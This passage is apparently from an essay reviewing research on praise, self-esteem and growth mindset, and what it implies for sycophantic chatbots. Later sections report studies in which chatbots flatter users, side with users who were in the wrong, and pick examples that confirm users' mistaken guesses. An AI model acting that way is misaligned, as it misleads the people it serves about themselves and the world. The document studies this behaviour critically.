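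The researchers measured how much children changed their movement after a failed attempt, and interpreted larger changes as exploring for a better movement. Among children with lower self-esteem (more than 0.93 standard deviations below the average), those who heard "You did well!" explored more than those who heard inflated praise or no praise. Among children with high self-esteem, plain praise had the opposite effect. The interaction between plain praise and self-esteem was statistically significant (p = 0.012), and it held in several checks, including one that excluded children whose parents had got the wording wrong. The effects were small.

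Inflated praise made no detectable difference compared with no praise, at any level of self-esteem. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that being watched while doing an unfamiliar task may already have made less confident children so anxious that inflated praise couldn't add much to their anxiety. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

Both experiments found that less confident children do better after plain praise than after inflated praise. But the second found that inflated praise failed to help, which is a weaker claim than the first paper's subtitle, "The Adverse Impact of Inflated Praise". The harm to an insecure child may mostly be missing the encouragement that a simple "you did well" would have given.

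### Self-esteem and narcissism over time

An experiment with a single compliment in a museum can't show the effects of years of inflated praise. In *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates*, Brummelman, Nelemans and colleagues (2017) observed how 120 Dutch parents praised their children, aged 7 to 11, and then followed the families over time. More inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem later, but plain praise did not. Inflated praise also predicted higher narcissism, but only in children whose self-esteem was already high.

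Together with the earlier home observations, this suggests a loop in which a child seems unsure, the parents inflate their praise, and the child becomes even less sure. BOLD's *The delicate art of raising children's self-esteem* describes how the child might at first feel proud and think "Maybe I am incredible!", then worry about falling short as setbacks come. As with the earlier studies of praise at home, though, parents may instead be inflating their praise because a child's confidence has already started to fall.

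The group's research on narcissism concerns parental overvaluation, a broader habit of seeing one's child as more special and more deserving than other children. For *Origins of narcissism in children* (2015), 565 children and their parents filled in questionnaires four times, six months apart. The children were 7 to 12 years old, the age when differences in narcissism first appear.

*The Apple of Daddy's Eye*, an Italian study of fathers and children, reviews results showing that overvaluation by either parent predicted a later rise in the child's narcissism. Overvalued children did not gain self-esteem, which was predicted by parental warmth instead. Parents who try to raise a child's self-esteem by treating her as exceptional may therefore make her more narcissistic, while affection that doesn't judge how good she is seems to do more for her self-esteem.

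This evidence has less bearing on compliments. Overvaluation is a belief about the child, and parents can act on it in many ways besides praise, such as demanding special treatment at school. Parents who overvalue their children tend to be more narcissistic themselves, so children may partly inherit or copy the trait. *Narcissistic traits in young people* also found a strong association between overvaluation and grandiose narcissism, but it relied on young people's memories of their parents, and those with a grandiose view of themselves may well remember being adored even if they weren't.

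### Adults and flattery

*Reactions to flattery as a function of self-esteem* (Colman and Olver, 1978) compares two theories of how adults respond to flattery. According to self-enhancement theory, people want to think well of themselves, so flattery should appeal most to those with low self-esteem. Those same people should find flattery hard to accept according to consistency theory, because people trust information that fits what they already believe.

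Both theories are partly right. For *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987), Swann, Griffin and colleagues recruited about 100 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a scale of social self-esteem. Each student read a short speech in front of a one-way mirror, then received a handwritten assessment, prepared in advance, that described them as either socially confident or socially unsure. The students rated its accuracy from 5 to 45. Those with positive self-views gave the favourable assessment an average of 32.5 and the unfavourable one 10.5, while those with negative self-views gave them 20.6 and 29.2. But the favourable assessment made students feel better whatever they thought of themselves.

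Kwang and Swann (2010) pooled many such studies in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* and again found that people's beliefs about feedback depend heavily on whether it matches their self-view, while their feelings about it depend mostly on whether it is pleasant. So a chatbot user who is unsure of herself may enjoy a flattering reply and rate it highly without believing it.

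The children in the drawing experiment found the inflated praise sincere. If a child dismissed the praise, it might not harm her, because it would set no standard for her to meet. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that praise conflicts only with what a child believes about the thing being praised, and a child who is unhappy with herself in general may have no firm opinion of her drawing. By the same reasoning, someone who is sure that he writes badly might dismiss praise for his "incredible prose", while someone who is insecure in general but new to writing might believe it and feel he has to live up to it.

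People can also learn to accept compliments. *More than words* (2007) found that adults with low self-esteem tended to resist kind words from their romantic partners. When the researchers changed how abstractly these adults described a recent compliment, the adults could feel as good about it as people with high self-esteem did.

The closest evidence of this fear of missing a standard in adults is a 2005 study by Wood and colleagues, which Brummelman and colleagues cite. In that study, very positive feedback, such as a high test score, made people with low self-esteem afraid of failing in future. But a test score is different from a compliment, and the study did not compare calling work "good" with calling it "incredibly good". Brummelman and colleagues also expect inflated praise to affect people less as they get older, because adults tend to depend less on what others think of them.

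### How an average can hide the harm

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot starts calling its users' work incredible, and a developer measures how many users then try a hard task. The praise makes the 30% of users with low self-esteem 10 percentage points less likely to try it, and everyone else 5 points more likely. The average change is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 = +0.5 points. If 500 of 1,000 users would have tried the task before, 505 would try it now. The developer would see a tiny improvement, even though 30 fewer users with low self-esteem would try the task.

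In the museum experiment, neither inflated nor plain praise had a reliable overall effect on which drawings children chose. In the virtual reality experiment, plain praise encouraged children with low self-esteem to explore and discouraged those with high self-esteem, but its estimated average effect on exploration was 0.00. A study of chatbot praise that reported only an average could miss opposing effects like these.

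To find the harm, researchers would have to measure users' self-esteem before the conversation and recruit far more people than they would need to estimate the average effect. If the developer in the example ran an experiment on 1,000 users and gave half of them the compliment, each half would include about 150 people with low self-esteem. The experiment would fail to detect a 10-point drop among them more than half the time.

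The example also assumes that everyone gets the same praise. Adults in the first 2014 study inflated their praise almost twice as often for children with low self-esteem. If the chatbot did likewise, inflating its praise for all insecure users but only half of the others, the average would fall by 1.25 points instead of rising by 0.5, a change still small enough to overlook.

A chatbot could easily pick up this habit. A user who shares a poem and says it is probably terrible gives a clear sign of insecurity, and a comforting reply would naturally call the poem wonderful. If human raters share the intuitions of those 712 adults, they will tend to prefer that reply, and preference training will reinforce it. Researchers would need to measure whether current models do inflate their praise for insecure users.

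Some insecure users may also seek praise. *Praise addiction in children* studied 221 children aged 7 to 13 and found that those who relied most heavily on praise tended to have lower self-esteem. They also worked harder to get it, even as it took more effort. Few children relied on praise this heavily, and the study did not show that praise had caused them to. But a chatbot will give a user another compliment on request, without the work those children had to do.

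## The case that the praise and mindset findings are too weak to rely on

Mueller and Dweck never had more than 46 children in a group, and the drawing experiment loses its main result when analysts leave out a handful of children. Some psychologists doubt that teachers should act on this kind of research, and their doubts apply equally to anyone hoping to use it for chatbots. But much of their evidence comes from studies of mindset and school grades in which nobody praised anyone. People often run together three separate claims:

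- Person praise makes people react worse to failure.
- Praise changes mindset, so a child who hears that she is smart comes to see ability as fixed.
- Mindset changes achievement, so pupils who believe ability can grow get better grades.

In Dweck's theory, a child who is told she is smart starts to think of ability as fixed, so she gives up more easily after a bad test and ends the year with lower grades. But any one of these claims could be true without the others. Being called smart might make failure hurt because the child has a reputation to lose, whatever she believes about ability. And a child's mindset might affect her grades even if a stranger's compliment never changed that mindset.

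### Li and Bates's three experiments

Yue Li and Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh tested the claims about failure and achievement with 624 Chinese schoolchildren. Their preprint, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, presented all three experiments as failed replications. The journal version is *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019).

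Study 1 closely followed Mueller and Dweck's procedure, including the two sentences of praise and the reported failure, with 190 children in Harbin. Li and Bates left out the group that heard only a score, so that each remaining group would be larger. Study 1 could therefore show whether one kind of praise led to better results than the other, but not whether praise for intelligence did harm.

On the puzzles after the failure, children praised as smart scored 0.24 standard deviations lower than those praised for effort. In the preprint, Li and Bates described this as "not significant by conventional standards" (p = 0.064). In the published abstract, the p-value is 0.049 and the praise "was associated with performance". The evidence is nearly the same, but the experiment looks like a failed replication in the preprint and a partial success in the published version. The preprint's result also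 depended on the analysis, with p rising to 0.102 without an adjustment for how well the children had done on the hard set.

The size of the effect is more informative than whether its p-value is below 0.05. Li and Bates put the gap in the original experiment at about 1.3 standard deviations, or 20 points on an IQ scale. The gap they found themselves would be less than 4 points on that scale.

The type of praise had no reliable effect on any of the eight measures of motivation and attribution taken from the original study. In the preprint, the children praised as smart were, if anything, slightly more eager to take the puzzles home. This seriously weakens the claim about failure, because lower enjoyment after failing was Mueller and Dweck's most consistent result.

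Studies 2 and 3, with 222 and 211 children, added a third group. Li and Bates thought that effort praise combined two messages, that hard work pays off and that ability can grow. To separate them, they told the third group that nobody can change their basic ability, but that working hard at hard problems is "how we get hard things done". If children benefit from believing that ability can grow, this message should have held them back.

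In Study 2, the three groups scored about the same on both easier and harder puzzles after the bad news. In Study 3, according to the preprint, effort praise led to better scores than intelligence praise on the easier puzzles, by 0.26 standard deviations (p = 0.044), but the new sentence did at least as well, with an advantage of 0.36 (p = 0.006). Neither made a difference on the harder puzzles. This suggests that hearing about effort helps and that the belief about ability doesn't matter. The result is fragile, though, because the published abstract lists no significant effect of the original praise in either study.

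### Whether the three studies failed to replicate the original

Dweck and David Yeager, a psychologist who has led many of the large mindset trials, dispute the verdict. In *What Can Be Learned From Growth Mindset Controversies?* (Yeager and Dweck, 2020), they argue that each of the three experiments was too small and that it makes sense to combine them. When they did, the difference between the two kinds of praise was significant (p < 0.05), and they concluded that Li and Bates had "clearly replicated" the original.

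They have a point about size. With about 70 children in each group, as in Studies 2 and 3, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time, but would almost never miss one of 1.3. Averaging the preprint's three estimates for the easier puzzles, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a difference of about 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.34). The effect was therefore in the same direction as the original result, but about a seventh of the size.

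The combined result also covers only puzzle scores. Li and Bates did not analyse the attitude measures in Study 3 because they found no effect on performance that those measures might explain. The reanalysis therefore provides no support for the claim that praising children's intelligence makes them enjoy a task less after failing.

Another objection is that the Chinese children may not have felt they had failed. Progress Focused's *Growth mindset debunked?* (2020), a blog post sympathetic to Dweck, summarises a commentary in which Dweck and Yeager pointed out that these children scored nearly 2.5 standard deviations higher than Mueller and Dweck's had. A child who has just solved most of a set may not believe an adult who calls the result poor. Mueller and Dweck's children had solved very few of the hard puzzles, so being told they had done badly matched their experience. This difference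 could well have weakened the effect in China. But Mueller and Dweck's children believed the exaggerated scores they were given for the first set.

Replication databases don't settle the dispute. FORRT's search page, *Has this study been replicated?*, covers more than 4,400 findings, but FORRT warns that its coverage is incomplete. *Testing the association of growth mindset and grades across a challenging transition* (Li and Bates, 2020), which is listed there, reports an attempt to replicate a 2007 study of mindset and grades. Its entry is easy to mistake for one about the praise experiments. FORRT also labels a replication as successful, failed or mixed according to how its own authors describe it, so Study 1 could get a different label depending on which version of the paper someone read.

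### Later experiments on praise

*Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback on Children's Persistence and Self-Evaluations* (Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, 2024) also tested the claim about failure. Over Zoom, 150 American children aged seven and eight solved two easy on-screen tangram puzzles. After each, the experimenter said "You finished the puzzle!" One group heard nothing more, a second heard "You must be good at puzzles," and a third heard "You must have worked hard on that puzzle." A fourth heard that the puzzle must have been easy for them, and a fifth heard that it must have been easy to rotate and fit the pieces. All the children then got two minutes for a much harder puzzle, which they didn't finish.

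The researchers had registered their main prediction in advance. They expected children who heard process praise to persist more and rate themselves higher after failing than those who heard person praise. Neither difference was reliable. On a persistence score from 0 to 1, the process group averaged 0.64, the person group 0.59 and the control group 0.50. Calling the puzzle easy did not reliably change either outcome.

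In an exploratory comparison, process praise led to more persistence than no praise (d = 0.61, p = 0.022), but the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Person praise did not make children less persistent than the control group.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues chose 30 children per group to detect a large effect of 0.8. With groups of that size, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 is only about one in five. The persistence score also combined six barely related answers, including the child's choice of the next puzzle and explanation for the failure. A single unfinished puzzle may not feel like much of a failure when no adult calls it a poor result.

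A Belgian experiment made failure much harder for children to ignore. In *Perseverance in Physical Education*, Galle, Haerens and colleagues (2020) gave 176 children aged 9 to 13 easy exercises in coordination and ball handling, then told them "Well done", "Well done, you're very talented" or "Well done, you tried really hard and I appreciate your effort". Next, they gave the children exercises that were too difficult for their age and told them they had done badly, and "a whole lot worse than other children of your age". Afterwards, the children could choose whether to practise, for up to three minutes, and whether to do easy or difficult exercises.

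Children praised for effort practised for 138 seconds on average, compared with 105 seconds for those praised for talent and 93 for those who heard only "Well done". The effort group practised reliably longer than the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Children's actual skill at such exercises made no difference to these results.

The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. Those for Galle and colleagues come from their published averages.

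| Experiment and measure | Effort praise compared with person praise | Person praise compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Dweck, first study: change in puzzle score | 1.3 higher | about 0.6 lower |
| Li and Bates, three studies: easier puzzles | 0.24, 0.06 and 0.26 higher | no neutral group |
| Galle and colleagues: time spent practising | 0.49 higher | 0.18 higher (could be chance) |
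| Bennett-Pierre and colleagues: persistence | 0.22 higher (could be chance) | 0.41 higher (could be chance) |

In the newer experiments, children praised for effort still do better, usually by a modest amount, but the harm from person praise has not reappeared. Neither of the two experiments with a neutral group found that children gave up sooner after hearing that they were talented or good at puzzles. The shame that Brummelman and colleagues measured after children lost a game is still evidence of harm, but a child can feel ashamed and carry on practising.

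Older students may respond even less. *The Effect of Fostering a Growth Mindset in Primary School Children* (2025), a Dutch trial, cites an experiment by Glerum and colleagues that repeated Mueller and Dweck's procedure with 108 vocational students aged 17. The type of praise had no significant effect on them.

The trial itself tested something different, because nobody in it failed. The researchers taught 161 children aged 10 to 12 to solve probability problems, gave them all a score of 80% on a practice set and added a handwritten note to half the papers. The note praised the child's effort and said, "Working hard makes your brain stronger and smarter!" On the final test, children who got the note did no better than the others on familiar or new problems. No group received person praise. The result counts against the idea that praising effort improves learning when things are going well,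 but it has little bearing on how people react to failure.

These experiments provide little evidence that praise changes mindset. Li and Bates used the children's mindsets to predict their grades and scores, but did not report whether praise had changed those mindsets. The Dutch researchers measured mindset before giving any praise. The claim still depends heavily on the last of Mueller and Dweck's six studies, which had 15 or 16 children in each group, and on observations of families, which cannot show cause and effect. The standard mindset questionnaire is also in doubt, because people interpret its statements about intelligence differently.

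### The dispute over mindset programmes

Most of the public argument has been about whether mindset changes achievement. Researchers usually test this by teaching students that ability can develop. In one American programme, which took less than an hour online, ninth graders read that the brain gets stronger with exercise, like a muscle, and wrote about times they had improved after struggling. They also wrote a letter to encourage a future student who felt too stupid to succeed. The researchers then looked at their grades.

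*A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues, 2019) tested this programme on a nationally representative sample of more than 12,000 US students. The programme raised average grades among lower-achieving students by about a tenth of a grade point. It also made students in general more likely to take harder maths classes. According to Yeager and Dweck, an independent evaluation and a trial in Norway found similar effects. Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching "Growth Mindsets" to Motivate Students* reports the argument that a small rise like this could decide whether a student passes an exit exam.

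Sisk and colleagues (2018), in *To What Extent and Under Which Circumstances Are Growth Mind-Sets Important to Academic Achievement?*, pooled earlier studies and found only weak evidence that growth mindset programmes work. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, then pooled 63 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.05. At that size, the average student who took the programme would do better than about 52% of those who did not. Macnamara and Burgoyne contrasted this with Dweck's statement that a person's mindset "profoundly affects the way you lead your life", and concluded that positive results are "rare and possibly spurious".

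A competing meta-analysis, by Jeni Burnette and six colleagues, reached a more favourable conclusion. It covered 53 samples and focused on students the original researchers had expected to benefit most, such as those with low grades. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* reports its estimated effects as 0.14 for these groups when the programme had gone to plan, and 0.04 for other students. Results varied widely, and according to *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries*, the effect of a future programme could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.08 to 0.35. KQED's *Does growth mindset matter?* notes that in a few cases students' performance or well-being got worse.

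The two teams' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. If a fifth of students belonged to the groups expected to benefit, Burnette's estimates would average 0.06, almost the same as Macnamara and Burgoyne's 0.05. Both teams find that a typical student gains almost nothing, but they disagree about whether the larger gain among struggling students is real.

Defenders say the theory predicts this variation. According to Yeager and Dweck, it is about how people respond to setbacks and was never meant to explain most of the differences in grades. A student who finds school easy has few setbacks to respond to, so an average over all students will hide the benefit to those who struggle.

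They make a similar complaint about how Sisk and colleagues calculated a correlation of only 0.09 between mindset and achievement. Three very large surveys supplied 81% of the participants, but the method gave each of them roughly the same weight as studies of ten people or fewer. The large surveys found stronger correlations, about 0.27 with test scores among some 300,000 pupils in California and 0.34 among tenth graders in Chile. But Li and Bates point out that doing well at school may itself lead children to believe that ability can grow.

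Li and Bates found no correlation between growth mindset and grades, and Yeager and Dweck suggest that this may be because the study took place in China. In a survey of 15-year-olds in 74 nations, pupils with more of a growth mindset had higher scores in 72 of them, and China was one of the two exceptions. *Relationships between growth mindsets and math achievement across socioeconomic status* also describes weak or absent links in Chinese samples. The country could well explain the missing link with grades, but it does less to explain why praise had such a small effect in the same schools, because the survey did not measure praise.

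Critics answer that the programmes seem to work best in the weakest studies. Macnamara and Burgoyne rated each study against a list of good practices, such as random assignment and registering the analysis in advance. After they accounted for these practices, the average effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also tested whether the programmes worked better for some kinds of student, and found no reliable differences of the sort defenders describe.

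They also looked for publication bias, which occurs when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Their *Supplemental Online Materials* give two corrected estimates, 0.01 and 0.04. They prefer the lower one, following a standard rule for choosing between the two methods. The supplement also compares papers by researchers who had a financial incentive to find that mindset programmes work with papers by those who had none. Of the first group, 67% reported at least one significant benefit to achievement, compared with 35% of the second.

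That comparison is suggestive, but researchers who sell or advise on a programme may also have spent longer developing it. Yeager's team refined theirs over several years with focus groups and pilot studies. The national experiment was also large, so its result is hard to dismiss as luck. The critics have a stronger argument about the category "expected to benefit", which is broad and has included students with fixed mindsets, students with low grades and students from ethnic minorities. With so many groups to choose from, some will show a benefit by chance.

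### What weak results on grades imply for praise

A mindset programme that fails to raise grades doesn't refute the claim that person praise makes failure harder to take. The programmes teach students about the brain but don't praise them, and most of the trials measure grades, often months later. Both sides distinguish these programmes from praise. Macnamara and Burgoyne left Glerum's praise experiment out of their meta-analysis because praising effort does not teach students that ability can change. For the same reason, Yeager and Dweck object to Li and Bates's description of effort praise as a growth mindset treatment. But this means defenders can't count the national experiment as support for praising effort, since it didn't test that.

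Even if person praise affected grades by changing mindset, the effect could be tiny. If the praise shifted mindset by half a standard deviation, and a full standard deviation of mindset shifted grades by 0.1, the praise would shift grades by 0.05. No praise experiment has been nearly large enough to detect that. The praise might still noticeably affect how a child feels on the afternoon of a bad test.

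Some evidence links mindset to reactions of this kind. In three surveys of more than 23,000 students in the United States and Norway, those with more of a fixed mindset were more likely to agree that a bad grade "means I'm probably not very smart at math" (correlations of 0.23 to 0.29). In mainland China, where a growth mindset is not associated with higher test scores, a fixed mindset was more strongly associated with fear of failure than in any other country in the international survey. A study of 438 American undergraduates found weak or absent links between mindset and their goals and explanations, but Yeager and Dweck object that none of its questions were about an actual failure. All of this evidence is correlational, and students who do badly may come to doubt both their ability and the idea that ability can change.

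The weak results on grades count against the more alarming warnings about praise. An hour of carefully designed lessons and exercises on how ability grows does very little for most students' grades. One sentence of praise from a stranger or a chatbot is unlikely to do much lasting damage by changing the same beliefs. If person praise does cause lasting harm, it probably takes many repetitions or works through something other than mindset, such as the person's desire to protect a reputation.

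Anyone testing praise from chatbots should also expect a much smaller effect than Mueller and Dweck reported. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.3 standard deviations between two kinds of praise, an experiment needs about ten people in each group. For a gap of 0.2, close to the average across Li and Bates's three studies, it needs about 390 in each group.

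## The case that agreement, not praise, does the harm in chatbots

The chatbot that called the would-be café owner a natural entrepreneur also agreed with her that such cafés hardly ever fail. That agreement could lead her to sign a ten-year lease, while the compliment may please her for an afternoon. On this view, a flattering chatbot is dangerous because it gives people a one-sided picture of the world, and its compliments mostly make the conversation more enjoyable.

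Unlike most of the research on praise, the evidence for this view comes from adults talking to chatbots. But the experiments usually changed several things about the chatbot at once, so it is often hard to tell whether agreement or praise caused the results.

### One-sided facts and affirmation

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Hedrih describes the four conditions in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, a second with one that questioned their views, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.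 Everyone rated their position on gun control and how certain they were of it before and after the conversation.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made people's opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made opinions less extreme by 2.28 points. These shifts are small, but they came from a single short conversation. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the chatbot with no special instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme.

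The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, tested which part of the chatbot's behaviour mattered. Some of the affirming chatbots gave facts that supported the user's opinion, and others gave none. The researchers divided the questioning chatbots in the same way. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to an affirming one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to a questioning one. Without facts, this difference disappeared. Affirmation did explain how much people enjoyed the conversation.

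The study by Rathje and colleagues is the best direct evidence for this view, but it doesn't isolate praise. The affirmation, which they call "validation", meant supporting someone's political opinion, and a chatbot can do that without complimenting the person.

One result also counts against this view. The sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A list of facts about immigration is unlikely to make someone feel more empathetic, so the affirmation probably contributed. If so, affirmation can change people's beliefs about themselves as well as their moods, and those are the beliefs that matter in the theory of person praise.

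The effect on how people rate themselves relative to the average person may not be robust. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues found that these ratings were not reliably higher among people who had used an affirming chatbot for three weeks than among people who had used a neutral one (d = 0.06).

### How well-chosen examples mislead a careful person

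One-sided facts can mislead even someone who doesn't want approval. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a game in which people try to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6.

Suppose a player thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any three even numbers". The second is correct, but she tells the chatbot the first, and it gives her another example that fits her guess, 8-10-12. She assumes the chatbot picked this example at random from all those the true rule allows. If only one in ten sets of three even numbers goes up by two, the example would then be ten times as likely under her rule as under the other, so she becomes 91% confident in her guess. A second example of the same kind takes her to 99%. Her arithmetic is right, but the chatbot chose both examples to fit her guess.

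Batista and Griffiths state the argument in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If h is a possible rule, d₀ is what the player has already seen and d₁ is the new example, her new belief is

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

This works if d₁ comes from the true rule. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from p(d | h*), the data we would expect if the player's guess, h*, were true. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people guess each rule in proportion to how likely they think it is, their average belief after the exchange is the same as before.

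In the example, half of the players would guess the wrong rule and become 91% sure of it. The other half would guess the correct rule and end up, on average, 9% sure of the wrong one. Average belief in the wrong rule would still be 50%, even though individual players had become more confident. The first example from an unbiased chatbot would have ruled out the wrong guess nine times out of ten.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to play the game with GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of three numbers, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. The table shows four of the five conditions.

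| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. The difference between people whose examples fitted their guess and people whose examples contradicted it could have been chance. The exact size of the fall in confidence is also uncertain, because 16% of the people who saw random examples never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess.

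The fifth condition comes closest to a test of praise. The chatbot enthusiastically supported people's thinking and tried to make them feel intelligent and correct, but had no instructions about which examples to choose. In this group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, about twice the share in the group with the ordinary chatbot. With about a hundred people in each group, that is roughly twelve people against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the results show no sign that enthusiasm made people worse at finding the rule, which is what we would expect to see if the choice of examples does the damage.

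The game is abstract and the stakes are low. The ordinary chatbot may also have chosen examples that fit the player's guess for an innocent reason, since a player who states a guess could be asking for help checking it. But the effect on the player is the same whatever the reason, and Batista and Griffiths suggest that it could contribute to the delusions some heavy users have developed.

### Quarrels and apologies

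Agreement may do more damage when the user has treated someone badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action "48% more" than humans did. The paper's summary gives the overall figure as 49%.

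In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of cases. The models endorsed it in 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%, more than twice the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats the phrase "48 percent more than humans did", which sounds like about one and a half times the human rate, but the 48 is a difference in percentage points.

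Those rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which made up most replies from both humans and models. By the preprint's counts, about 25% of all model replies and 12% of all human replies clearly endorsed the action. The models still endorsed users' actions about twice as often as humans did, but the gap is 13 percentage points rather than 48. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

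The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, such as one over an expensive Christmas present, and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

People who got the supportive reply felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and by 1.04 for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

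One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, making it either warm and friendly or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports the claim that the content of a reply does the harm. But a warm tone is not the same as praise, and nobody tested whether adding or removing compliments would change the results.

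The comparison may also overstate the harm of agreement. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than agreement making them less so. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval.

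Ibrahim and colleagues made the missing comparison, between an affirming chatbot and a neutral one, in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no less willing to consider that person's perspective. Perhaps agreement does little harm here, or perhaps a neutral reply does the same harm by leaving the user's account unchallenged. If the second is right, training a chatbot to stop agreeing wouldn't be enough, and it would also have to raise the other person's side of the story.

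### Ordinary chatbots and everyday decisions

Most of these experiments used chatbots instructed to agree, and some compared them with chatbots instructed to disagree. Neither design shows whether people would be better off without the chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided, either alone or after talking for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their choice.

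The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's initial leaning, and it tended to flatter users in all 30 tasks. Even so, it made people less extreme. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations. It also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

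The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. The moderating effect then almost disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than if they had decided alone. So more agreement does push people towards their first inclination, but at the level found in ordinary chatbots, the useful information seems to outweigh the bias. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it. Consistent with this, talking to a chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly.

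This seems to contradict the guessing game, in which the ordinary chatbot made people overconfident. The difference may lie in how much opposing evidence people saw. A player in the guessing game sees only the examples the chatbot provides, and most of them fit her guess. Someone deciding how much to invest hears a biased selection of arguments, but more than a third of them are on the other side. If so, agreement is most dangerous when the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence and leaves out everything unfavourable.

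Conlon and Schwardmann also found that, among the parts of sycophancy they examined, the share of supporting arguments best predicted more extreme choices and flattery predicted them least. They found no sign that compliments make criticism easier to accept. But they did not vary flattery separately from agreement, so the comparison between the two rests on correlations. People also made these choices minutes after using the chatbot, and there is little reason to expect a compliment like "you're clearly a careful thinker" to change how much someone gives to a stranger.

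They also describe an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars. Agreement without flattery made people trust the AI more but hardly changed their attitudes.

In a smaller study of feedback on people's own work, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one ordinary, one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the accuracy-first version answered correctly 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

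These large differences had little effect on users. In one experiment, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with the chatbot, and the version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds, though those who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who used the ordinary one. In the other experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from the chatbot. The final emails were of similar quality whichever version gave the feedback.

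The writing study is the closest of these to a teacher praising a pupil's work. With only about 50 people per version, it could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also had to get feedback at least twice and hand in a revised draft, so it could not show whether flattery makes people stop revising too early.

### Weeks of conversation

The studies described so far lasted an hour or less, but many people talk to chatbots for months. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot, which affirmed one group's views, challenged another's and stayed neutral with the third. A fourth group used no chatbot.

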